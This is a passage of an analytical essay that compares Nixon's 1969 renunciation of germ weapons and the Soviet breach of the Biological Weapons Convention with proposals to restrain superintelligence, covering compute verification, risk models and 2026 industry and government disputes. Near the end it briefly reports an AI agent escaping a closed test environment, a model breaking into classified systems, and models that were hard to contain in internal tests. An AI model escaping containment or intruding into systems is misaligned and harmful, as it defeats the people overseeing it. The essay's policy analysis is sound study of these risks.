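### Weapons that rarely spread

Nixon's warning about global epidemics did not fit the American arsenal, whose diseases seldom pass between people. He may have had good reason to speak more broadly, because he was renouncing future weapons as well as existing ones, and another 25 years of research might have produced something contagious. The encephalitis virus could also have become established in animals in a new country. Still, the officials who advised him did not describe the existing stocks as likely to start a pandemic.

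The strongest reply is that a weapon can be uncontrollable without being contagious. Wind and sunlight affect a cloud of bacteria, and soldiers who breathe in the same cloud may receive very different doses. A commander would not know for days who was sick, and so couldn't plan an advance around the attack. This is what McRae meant by uncertain human response, and probably what the departments meant by an uncertain area of effect. On this view, the weapons had little military value partly because nobody could predict their effects, so uncontrollability and low military value are largely the same explanation.

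This preserves part of the rationale but changes the argument. A government can give up a weapon that may not work as intended without much fear or courage. An uncontrollable weapon, in the sense that AI writers intend, would endanger its owner even if it worked extremely well. The 1969 papers contain a great deal about unreliability but only a few remarks, chiefly from DuBridge and Kissinger, about this kind of danger.

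### Nixon's private remarks

Accounts of the decision often cite two blunt remarks attributed to Nixon, and both support the view that he did not think he was giving up much. William Safire, one of his speechwriters, recalled years later that Nixon had said the United States would never use germs anyway and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon also reportedly called the BWC a "jackass treaty".

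Neither remark is in the minutes of 18 November. Safire's story is a recollection and may not preserve the exact words, but the idea behind the remark is well documented. Wheeler had told the Council that without biological weapons the country would need a massive conventional or nuclear response, and Kissinger's memorandum listed the nuclear deterrent as the first reason for giving them up.

The "jackass" remark is weaker evidence about 1969. Nixon's contempt for a treaty that opened for signature in 1972 need not have extended to his own earlier decision, which did not depend on trusting Soviet promises. No White House recording can settle the matter, because he did not install his taping system until February 1971. The remark does fit the impression from the minutes that Nixon cared more about how the policy would look than about biological weapons.

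### The claim that survives

Javorsky's account, in which leaders saw biological weapons as a threat to humanity itself, fits Nixon's announcement much better than it fits the discussions that led to it. Russell's account, in which Nixon became convinced that the weapons made the United States less safe, is closer to what Meselson was arguing, but nobody made that case at the Council meeting. Either concern may have reached Nixon in a conversation that left no record, but relying on that possibility would be guesswork.

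In 1969 American officials doubted that they could predict or contain the effects of biological weapons, and this doubt helped persuade them that a cheap, unpopular weapon was not worth keeping when they had nuclear and chemical ones. Scientists supplied much of the doubt, and public criticism made the White House listen. So uncontrollability can be one of the reasons a powerful state gives something up, and one that the state is proud to announce. Nixon never had to decide whether it was reason enough to give up a technology that the generals wanted, because by the end of the meeting even Wheeler was no longer asking to keep biological weapons.

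## The Soviet programme and the treaty without inspections

At about the time the American Joint Chiefs gave up their biological weapons with little argument, a Soviet general and a rising Soviet biochemist asked for a much larger programme and got it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and, while a member, ran the largest biological weapons programme in the world. People who cite the treaty as a model for AI often leave this out.

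Most of the evidence about the programme comes from scientists who worked on it. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed many of them over more than ten years for a history they published in 2012. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that Russia still keeps the main documents secret and that these scientists lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. Historians therefore know much more about what the Soviet Union built than about why its leaders chose to build it.

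### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet programme began in 1928, fifteen years before the American one, but had stalled by the late 1960s. Some senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless, and Igor Domaradskij, one of its scientists, said the military command had considered closing it. According to Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee instead approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty. The programme became a violation in March 1975, when the treaty entered into force.

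Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of arms control lessons for AI agreements. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, says the Defence Ministry's own sites probably employed another 15,000. It also says Biopreparat cost 1.5 billion roubles or more over its first 15 years, which was a lot for biology but little compared with the cost of nuclear weapons.

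At least nine Soviet sites could each make hundreds of tonnes of agent. The United States held a little over 200 pounds of anthrax in 1969, though that figure measures stocks and the Soviet one measures capacity. Leitenberg describes seven or eight of the Soviet factories as reserves that would have begun production if the leadership expected a major war.

The Soviet arsenal included anthrax, tularaemia and the encephalitis virus, which the Americans had also developed. It also included smallpox and plague, which pass from person to person. Nixon's warning about global epidemics fits the Soviet arsenal much better than the American one.

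In a programme code-named Ferment, Soviet scientists also tried to genetically engineer plague bacteria to resist common antibiotics and to add genes from haemorrhagic fever viruses to smallpox. Ferment began before the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of the same techniques, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. In 1980 the treaty's members confirmed that it covered genetically engineered weapons, which the Soviet Union had by then been working on for years. The results may have disappointed the military. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, but Leitenberg found that the stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains.

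The armed forces could spray the agents from medium bombers or drop them in small bombs. Neither method could reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe. Wasil and colleagues write that the programme also prepared agents for intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence of a warhead to carry them.

### Why the leadership expanded it

The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country. Soviet biology lagged far behind the West, largely because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, who later defected, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to apply the new biotechnology to weapons, and modelled his letter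 on one a physicist had sent Stalin about the atomic bomb. He reportedly said that the Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas allows that the remark may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists named Ovchinnikov as the man who won the leadership's support. Some thought he had no interest in weapons himself.

Meselson used his standing to persuade American officials that germ weapons were not worth having, while Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet officials that they were, because weapons were the surest way to fund his science. The contrast is awkward for people who hope that scientists will talk governments out of dangerous technology.

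General Yefim Smirnov had run the military side of the programme since the 1950s. Some of his colleagues argued, much as Kissinger did, that a country with nuclear weapons did not need biological ones. Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Smirnov probably answered that the Americans were lying and had moved their programme out of the Defense Department into universities and private companies.

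Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed Soviet scientists about secret laboratories, and all of them had attended briefings at which the KGB said that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation round former weapons buildings that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

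The United States had itself encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to send messages claiming that the offensive programme continued in secret. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish". The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their history that the mistaken belief in American cheating "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work (quoted in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012).

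The belief's influence on the leadership is much less clear. Leitenberg found no mention of the American messages in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, and Soviet intelligence never located a secret American programme. Zilinskas assumes that the heads of the intelligence agencies knew the Americans had stopped but did not necessarily tell their subordinates. Former weapons scientists also have an obvious reason to remember their programme as a response to an American one. The leadership had other motives too. The armed forces routinely copied new American technology, and in 1971 Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo that large military programmes would continue while the country took Western credits and technology.

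The lack of inspections had a more limited effect than writers on AI tend to suppose. It made cheating much less risky, and it left any Soviet official who doubted the KGB's story with no inspectors' reports to check it against, but it did not give Soviet leaders a reason to want the weapons. By Leitenberg's account, the superpowers removed two provisions from the British draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections. Moscow had refused inspections, and Washington, which was giving up its own weapons anyway, did not insist. Britain itself had told the disarmament conference in 1968 that verification in the usual sense was not possible for biological weapons.

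### How the programme came to light

In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a violation, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect the plant. Meselson, among others, thought the Soviet explanation plausible through the 1980s. He took a team to the city in 1992 and concluded that the spores had come from the plant.

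Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme to British and American officials. The two governments privately confronted Moscow in spring 1990. Biopreparat drafted a reply, which Ken Alibek, a senior official there who defected in 1992, delivered to the Soviet foreign ministry. His memoir calls the draft a "lie from beginning to end", as quoted in a presentation from CISSM (2013), the University of Maryland research centre where Leitenberg worked.

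Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. Politburo papers show that the leadership discussed it in November 1986, when officials proposed destroying the stocks and keeping everything else. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme, without success. Yet Gorbachev had stopped nuclear tests on his own initiative and signed agreements to make large cuts in nuclear weapons.

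Boris Yeltsin took over in January 1992 and, under American pressure, admitted publicly that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the treaty. Leitenberg says the programme continued until that March. Yeltsin promised to end it but left the same officers in charge, and in September Russia agreed to let foreigners into its military laboratories. The talks on access lasted until 1996 and failed. The three main military sites remain closed to outsiders, and under Vladimir Putin officials have gone back to describing the Soviet work as purely defensive.

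Diplomats have tried since then to give the treaty a means of verification. Members began exchanging annual reports on their laboratories and defence programmes in 1987, and in 1991 they set up a group of experts to study stronger measures. The United States rejected the resulting protocol in 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets and partly because, in Ambassador Donald Mahley's words, it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". In 2022 the members created a working group on strengthening the treaty. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system could compare reports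 and public data and flag oddities for people to investigate, but could not create inspection powers that members have not agreed to. Its data would also have large gaps, since 74 of the 113 states that submitted reports kept theirs restricted, according to the treaty office's 2025 annual report. The working group had five days of negotiation left after its August 2026 session, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), and compliance is one of seven subjects on which it must report to a review conference in 2027. On 7 December Guterres told the group that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

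### What the cheating does to each argument

Neither American restraint nor the treaty stopped the biological arms race. Tegmark told Meselson in 2019 that the world had avoided one, but the Soviet Union sped up its programme after the Americans stopped theirs. Trager makes the smaller claim that the treaty discouraged everyone else. That may well be right, and Leitenberg adds that the Soviet programme apparently did not lead to weapons in other countries. But this offers little reassurance about superintelligence, because the few states that could build it matter most, and cheating by one of them could be enough for a disaster.

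The claim that a state can gain by stopping alone still holds. The United States gave up a cheap programme, no longer risked accidents like the one at Sverdlovsk, and lost no war or negotiation for lack of biological weapons. Nothing suggests that the Soviet Union would have done less if the Americans had continued, since Smirnov and Ovchinnikov could then have cited a real American programme. But the United States gained partly because Soviet biological weapons could not easily reach its cities and because it still had a nuclear deterrent. American troops and allies in Europe were within range, and Zilinskas thinks that NATO countries were poorly prepared for a biological attack.

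The idea the Soviet record weakens most is that every state draws the same lesson from an uncontrollable weapon. Soviet leaders had more direct experience of losing control of germs than American leaders did. In the late 1930s the deputy director of the main military laboratory caught plague from an experiment, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died, and the government moved the laboratory to an island. In the early 1970s smallpox escaped from an open-air test in the Aral Sea and killed several people in the port of Aralsk, yet the programme kept growing. After the Sverdlovsk accident, officials moved production to Kazakhstan. Each time, the government added distance or secrecy and kept the weapons.

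Soviet planners may have seen contagion as an advantage. Zilinskas suggests that smallpox or plague could have killed Americans who survived a nuclear war, while an ocean separated the epidemic from the Soviet Union. Many of the scientists named China as a target, but he expects that planners would have avoided using contagious germs there because they could have spread to neighbouring countries. None of these scientists had seen war plans, so this is informed guesswork. If it is right, Soviet officers understood that an epidemic could spread out of control and planned for it.

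The history also weakens Tegmark's argument that the Chinese Communist Party would never allow a superintelligence because it prizes control. The Soviet Communist Party also prized control, and it put smallpox into weapons. Tegmark could reply that vaccines and distance protected the Soviet population, while nothing similar would protect a country from a superintelligence it had built. That difference is real, but it would persuade only a government that already accepts it. Officials who trust their own containment might respond to an AI accident by moving the work somewhere more remote, as Soviet officials did in response to plague.

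### How writers on AI have handled it

Soon after the Red Lines campaign cited the BWC as proof that hostile states can cooperate, a reader of the organisers' announcement objected, quoting a blog post on the Soviet expansion. According to the post, some former Soviet biologists attributed the expansion to hints from intelligence officers that the Americans were probably cheating too, on the reasoning that no one would otherwise sign a treaty without verification. One of the organisers replied that the team knew this history and had mentioned enforcement and verification in the appeal because of it. The organiser added that an agency able to inspect AI companies, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would help tremendously, and offered to see about adding a caveat to the campaign's FAQ.

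This was a reasonable answer, but it means the BWC shows only that rivals can agree on a text. To show that rivals can cooperate despite distrust, the organisers would do better to cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has inspectors, or the missile treaties of the 1980s and 1990s.

Wasil and colleagues treat the Soviet programme as the most significant case of non-compliance with the BWC, and say the treaty failed to detect it because it relied on states' own reports. They conclude that an AI agreement will need strong verification, and suggest on-site inspections, continuous monitoring and hardware that alerts an international authority when it detects unauthorised code. Their other cases support this conclusion less well than they imply. An Iranian opposition group, not IAEA inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia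 had inspections until Russia stopped allowing them, and it expired in February 2026. Inspections make cheating harder and riskier, but they work only as long as states let the inspectors in.

A review of research restrictions that also covers the treatment of cryptography as a munition takes the BWC as a sign that a ban achieves little when nobody can check compliance. It notes that Soviet scientists continued genetic engineering during the voluntary pause of 1974. The review is also pessimistic about AI. It argues that governments could control nuclear research because a few equations and measurements were plainly sensitive and because bombs needed large, visible facilities, whereas an AI company can rent computing power. But a government can require cloud providers to identify their customers and report the largest jobs, and Soviet weapons scientists did not depend on an outside company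 in this way.

### Whether AI would be easier to check

Biological weapons programmes are hard to inspect because little distinguishes them from civilian work. Bacteria multiply, so a state that cheats can start again from one vial. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can clean it before inspectors arrive. Giordano (2025) argues in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* that the problem has grown because a weapon may now consist of data, design software and DNA orders spread over several countries.

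Unlike pathogens, the chips that train the largest AI models cannot reproduce. Only a handful of factories can make the most advanced ones, and a developer needs tens of thousands of them in one place or closely connected. They also need electricity and cooling. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and it can be detected from satellite pictures and its load on the grid. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, draws on research into where chips are, who owns them and how data centres are cooled. An agreement could also limit the amount of computation, which inspectors can in principle measure, whereas checking compliance with the BWC requires judging what a laboratory intends.

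Looking at a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what passes between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. Inspectors could then check a state's account of its computing against this record, without either side having to trust the other's processors. The paper does not address undeclared computers, which the Soviet experience suggests may be the harder half of the problem. Biopreparat's institutes were in plain view but falsely described, and the treaty did not require anyone to declare what went on in them. A country could similarly describe a training cluster as a weather-forecasting centre or a bank's servers.

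According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main international proposals for closer checks rely on tools that do not yet exist in a form reliable enough for a treaty. These tools include meters built into chips, cryptographic proof that a training run kept to the rules, and ways to check compliance that protect commercial secrets. One proposal, a "Global Compute Pause Button", would combine limits on computation with chip registers and licences that chips check offline. Secrecy could be as troublesome for AI as it was for biology in 2001, because companies and armies will not want foreign inspectors reading their code.

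The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* to point out that AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful system before it did harm. A limit on computation avoids this difficulty by regulating the size of training runs instead of what the finished models can do, so it may forbid harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

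Algorithms and copied models are much more like germs. A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same ability with fewer chips, so a limit that seems strict one year may allow too much a few years later. This is one plausible way governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, the subject of *The Closing Window* (2026). *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes further than most proposals by exploring whether states could check limits on the research itself, though it warns that such work could also guide evaders. If researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, limits on chips will slow them as well. If a small team can find them with modest computers, inspectors would have to watch people and ideas, as they would have had to in Soviet biology.

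A trained model is a file. With a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, it takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A state could steal a copy, or secretly keep one it had promised to delete, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A hidden copy is therefore quite like a vial of anthrax in a freezer. Verification looks more promising for stopping new training runs than for eliminating dangerous models that already exist, which is a reason to agree on limits early.

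States would probably also rely on insiders to report violations. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme after satellites and diplomats had failed to, so an AI agreement could usefully protect whistleblowers and offer them somewhere to go. But insiders may take years to come forward. More than 50,000 people worked on Soviet biological weapons, yet 14 years passed between the treaty's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. If AI systems come to do most of the research in a secret project, even fewer people will know enough to expose it.

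Detecting a violation would also have to lead to action. After 1989 the American and British governments knew that the Soviet Union was cheating, and they complained in private for more than two years while the programme continued. They wanted to finish arms treaties and avoid weakening Gorbachev. Governments that caught a rival breaking an AI agreement might have similar reasons to keep quiet. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that governments threaten sabotage. A treaty could instead set out penalties in advance, such as cutting off the supply of chips. If the rival's project were a few months from superintelligence, either response would have to work much faster than the diplomacy over Biopreparat did.

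## Whether states can afford to give up advanced AI

Someone can accept that biological weapons and superintelligence are both uncontrollable and still think the precedent useless, because states want AI much more than they wanted biological weapons. In 1969 even the Joint Chiefs stopped defending biological weapons by the end of one meeting. Governments and companies expect advanced AI to bring new medicines, faster science and military power, and they have no substitute for it.

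### How much risk a state should accept

Suppose a government must either build a technology or abstain from it. Let G be the value of the technology if the government keeps control of it, L the loss if control fails, A the value of abstaining, and q the chance of losing control. On average, building is worth (1 − q)G − qL. Building therefore pays only if

q < (G − A) / (G + L)

The expression on the right is the break-even risk. A government should abstain if it thinks the chance of losing control is higher than this. The figures below are illustrative. They set the value of controlled AI at 100, and only their proportions matter.

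| Case | G | A | L | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germ weapon that adds nothing to nuclear weapons | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Germ weapon with a slight use of its own | 1 | 0 | 100 | about 1% |
| Advanced AI, no rival | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Advanced AI, and a rival wins if the state abstains | 100 | −80 | 100 | 90% |
| Advanced AI, no rival, far worse loss of control | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | about 1% |
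| Advanced AI, a rival and far worse loss of control | 100 | −80 | 10,000 | about 1.8% |

In 1969, nuclear weapons already gave the United States nearly all the benefit of biological ones, so G was about equal to A and almost any risk was enough to justify stopping. Political embarrassment may have put G slightly below A, in which case Nixon would have been right to close the programme even if germs had been perfectly controllable. His decision therefore doesn't show how much weight his government gave to uncontrollability. Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons but evidently put G well above A, so the values of G and A are partly matters of opinion.

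Whether a state should give up advanced AI depends heavily on how likely it is to lose control and how bad that would be compared with success. If losing control would be as bad as success would be good, a state with no rival should build unless it thinks failure is more likely than not. If a rival would otherwise win, it should build at any risk up to 90 per cent. But if losing control would be a hundred times as bad as success would be good, which is a modest figure for anyone who expects human extinction, the state should build only if the risk is below about 1 per cent, or 1.8 per cent if a rival would otherwise win. A government could therefore rationally give up advanced AI even if it wanted it very much. The 1969 renunciation is not evidence that a government would do so, because American officials never had to weigh a large benefit against a large danger.

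A figure as low as −80 for abstaining is in keeping with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, compares AI with earlier arms control on eight factors, starting with strategic value. It rates the strategic value of chemical and biological weapons as low, and that of nuclear weapons as high but only for military purposes. It rates AI's value as extreme in both war and business, so military and commercial demand reinforce each other. The low rating for chemical weapons fits badly with the Joint Chiefs' defence of gas in 1969.

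In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager writes that the chemical weapons convention has a monitoring system, unlike the biological one, because governments thought gas was more effective on the battlefield. By that reasoning, a ban on superintelligence would need closer monitoring than either convention. He also offers a general rule that arms control does not happen "when it limits the power of the powerful".

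### When a rival carries on

The table gives A a fixed value, but A depends on what other states do. Abstaining does not protect a state from a rival that builds and then loses control. Suppose the rival is certain to build, the state would win if it also built, and the chance of failure is 10 per cent either way. With L at 10,000, abstaining is worth 0.9 × (−80) − 0.1 × 10,000, or −1,072. Building is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10,000, or −910. Both are very bad, but building is better however large L becomes, because the expected loss from failure is the same in both cases.

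Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a more general version for a race in which each side chooses when to deploy. In this model everyone bears the catastrophe, so its size does not affect the decision to deploy or wait. Tan finds a "suicide region" in which competitors expect a net loss and deploy anyway, and argues that smaller, earlier disasters would not stop them. Tegmark uses nearly the same phrase for a race he thinks self-interested governments would abandon. Tan reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that the rival is already racing.

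The cancellation fails if joining the race makes disaster more likely. Suppose a second builder raises the total risk from 10 to 12 per cent because both sides hurry. Building is then worth 0.88 × 100 − 0.12 × 10,000, or −1,112, and the state should abstain. With L this large, an extra 1.6 percentage points of risk is enough to change the decision.

Rendall and colleagues think racing adds risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay they discuss, thought the United States could reduce that risk by building a lead over China and then using part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes the US government wants to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that it does.

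It also matters whether a race has begun. Tan contrasts the "suicide region" with a RAND model in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. That model describes countries that have not started racing. Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, deny in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that anyone is currently in a race to AGI. They argue that a state that holds back makes its rivals substantially less likely to race, though they take no stand on how it should respond to a rival that is certain to race regardless. With Rendall, they add that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, and that Washington has let Nvidia ship some advanced chips to China. The Soviet Union's expansion of its biological weapons program after 1969 is evidence against the hope that restraint spreads, although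 its causes were largely domestic.

Abstaining may itself bring a benefit. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could make a preventive war less likely by showing that it is holding back. A rival would need to trust this restraint only until the strategic situation changed. If the argument is right, abstaining is worth more than a comparison of technologies alone would suggest.

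*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. When the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. If losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good, a state does best to pause provided its rival also pauses. Above about 8.9 times, it does best to pause even if its rival races. Between the two thresholds, both states would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.

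Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence lowers both thresholds. If the model's measure of that doubt doubles, the threshold of 8.9 falls to about 2.2. This is a problem for Roussel and colleagues' forecast that growing alarm is bringing a moratorium closer. Better models cause much of the alarm, but they also reduce doubt that superintelligence is possible, which raises the thresholds.

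Their moratorium is also milder than a renunciation. A state that pauses in the model can still win. Against an evenly matched rival that races, it has about an 18 per cent chance of getting to superintelligence first, and if both pause, one of them still gets there safely. So the model supports building slowly and carefully much more than it supports never building. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.)

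### What armies want

The Joint Chiefs did little to defend germ weapons in 1969, but in 2026 the Pentagon fought an American supplier over how freely it could use AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

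In March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive.

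The dispute was about who sets the limits. Anthropic did not ask the armed forces to do without AI, and neither side was arguing about superintelligence. But a department that would not let a supplier forbid two uses of a present-day model is unlikely to give up a much stronger one voluntarily. The Pentagon did give up one of the most capable models on the market, but here too it lost little because substitutes were available from other companies.

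Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as confirming that an Anthropic model called Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Miotti wants officials to conclude that such systems are dangerous. A general could agree and still badly want the model, because he needs it to find vulnerabilities in his own networks before an enemy does. Anthrax bombs had no comparable defensive use, since they did not protect soldiers from anthrax.

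### Who could give it up

Nixon's government owned everything he renounced, and his order was enough to end the work. No shareholders lost money, and no customers lost a product. By contrast, private companies build advanced AI, more than a billion people use it, and a great deal of money is at stake. Roussel and colleagues note that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered calls for a ban by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba, which has announced investments of more than $53 billion and a roadmap to superintelligence.

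An American president still has some power over companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company had to disable both temporarily. The Pentagon used a 2018 procurement law to exclude Claude. An administration can move quickly against one company, but forbidding every company to train more capable systems would go well beyond exports and procurement, and would probably take an act of Congress.

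Governments may find it easier to cut off the supply of advanced chips. Miotti notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and that Nvidia in the United States designs the great majority of the leading ones. A few governments acting together could therefore restrain everyone else's companies as well as their own, which would be closer to non-proliferation than to Nixon's unilateral renunciation.

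A company could also stop on its own, but its calculation differs from a government's. Its owners can lose only what they have invested, however much others lose, so L may look much smaller to them unless they believe AI could cause extinction. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize, so that coming second is less frightening. Tan concedes that nobody could collect damages after the worst kind of catastrophe, but the threat of liability might still make companies more careful.

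In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026), Ben Rhodes, a former deputy national security adviser to Barack Obama, describes how AI companies and the government pass responsibility to each other. The companies say that only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say that they could not stop anyway because of China. Rhodes calls this helplessness a myth. Events this year partly support him, since the government has halted particular models when it wanted to. But nobody has the authority over AI that Nixon had over germ weapons.

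### What decision-makers believe

By November 1969, nearly all of Nixon's advisers agreed that the United States should give up biological weapons. People with comparable influence over AI disagree about whether to restrain it, and the most worried of them mostly work outside government.

President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insists that the United States is ahead of China. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, say his administration resists regulation partly because it fears losing ground to competitors. But in 2025 Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Mullen once held the same post as Wheeler, but he no longer advises a president. A poll for the Future of Life Institute found that 64 per cent of Americans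 thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

OpenAI's leaders now sound rather like Nixon. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Here people who are building the technology give the uncontrollability rationale, and they hedge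 it with "may" as Nixon did with "potentially".

Nixon acted alone, though, and set no date for starting again. OpenAI wants its competitors to accept the same limits so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and it expects to loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improve. The same post calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's behaviour in September is a better parallel with 1969. After an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost".

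Many employees go further than their bosses. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said that many staff no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been hard to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several fear that executives will choose profit over safety. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly.

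In 1969 much of the doubt about biological weapons came from outside scientists such as Meselson, while the armed forces defended their weapons. Now some of the people who build AI systems have doubts about them, which makes the doubts harder to dismiss. But most of these people have kept building, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues.

Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent risk of catastrophe on surveys of AI researchers. A government that accepted this figure and had no rival should still build unless it thought losing control would be more than about 5.7 times as bad as success would be good. If a rival would otherwise be certain to win and keep control, the threshold rises to 11 times. Extinction would be far worse than that. So an official who wants to race must think the risk is much lower than researchers do, expect China to run the same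 risk whatever America does, or not have weighed success against losing control. In the last case, Meselson's kind of persuasion might still work.

### Giving up superintelligence alone

Advocates of restraint answer much of this by saying that they want to keep ordinary AI. OpenAI's leaders took this position as early as 2023, when Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever called for oversight of superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against applying "similar standards to technology far below this bar". Miotti's proposed treaty would ban only superintelligence, so hospitals, offices and armies would keep other AI.

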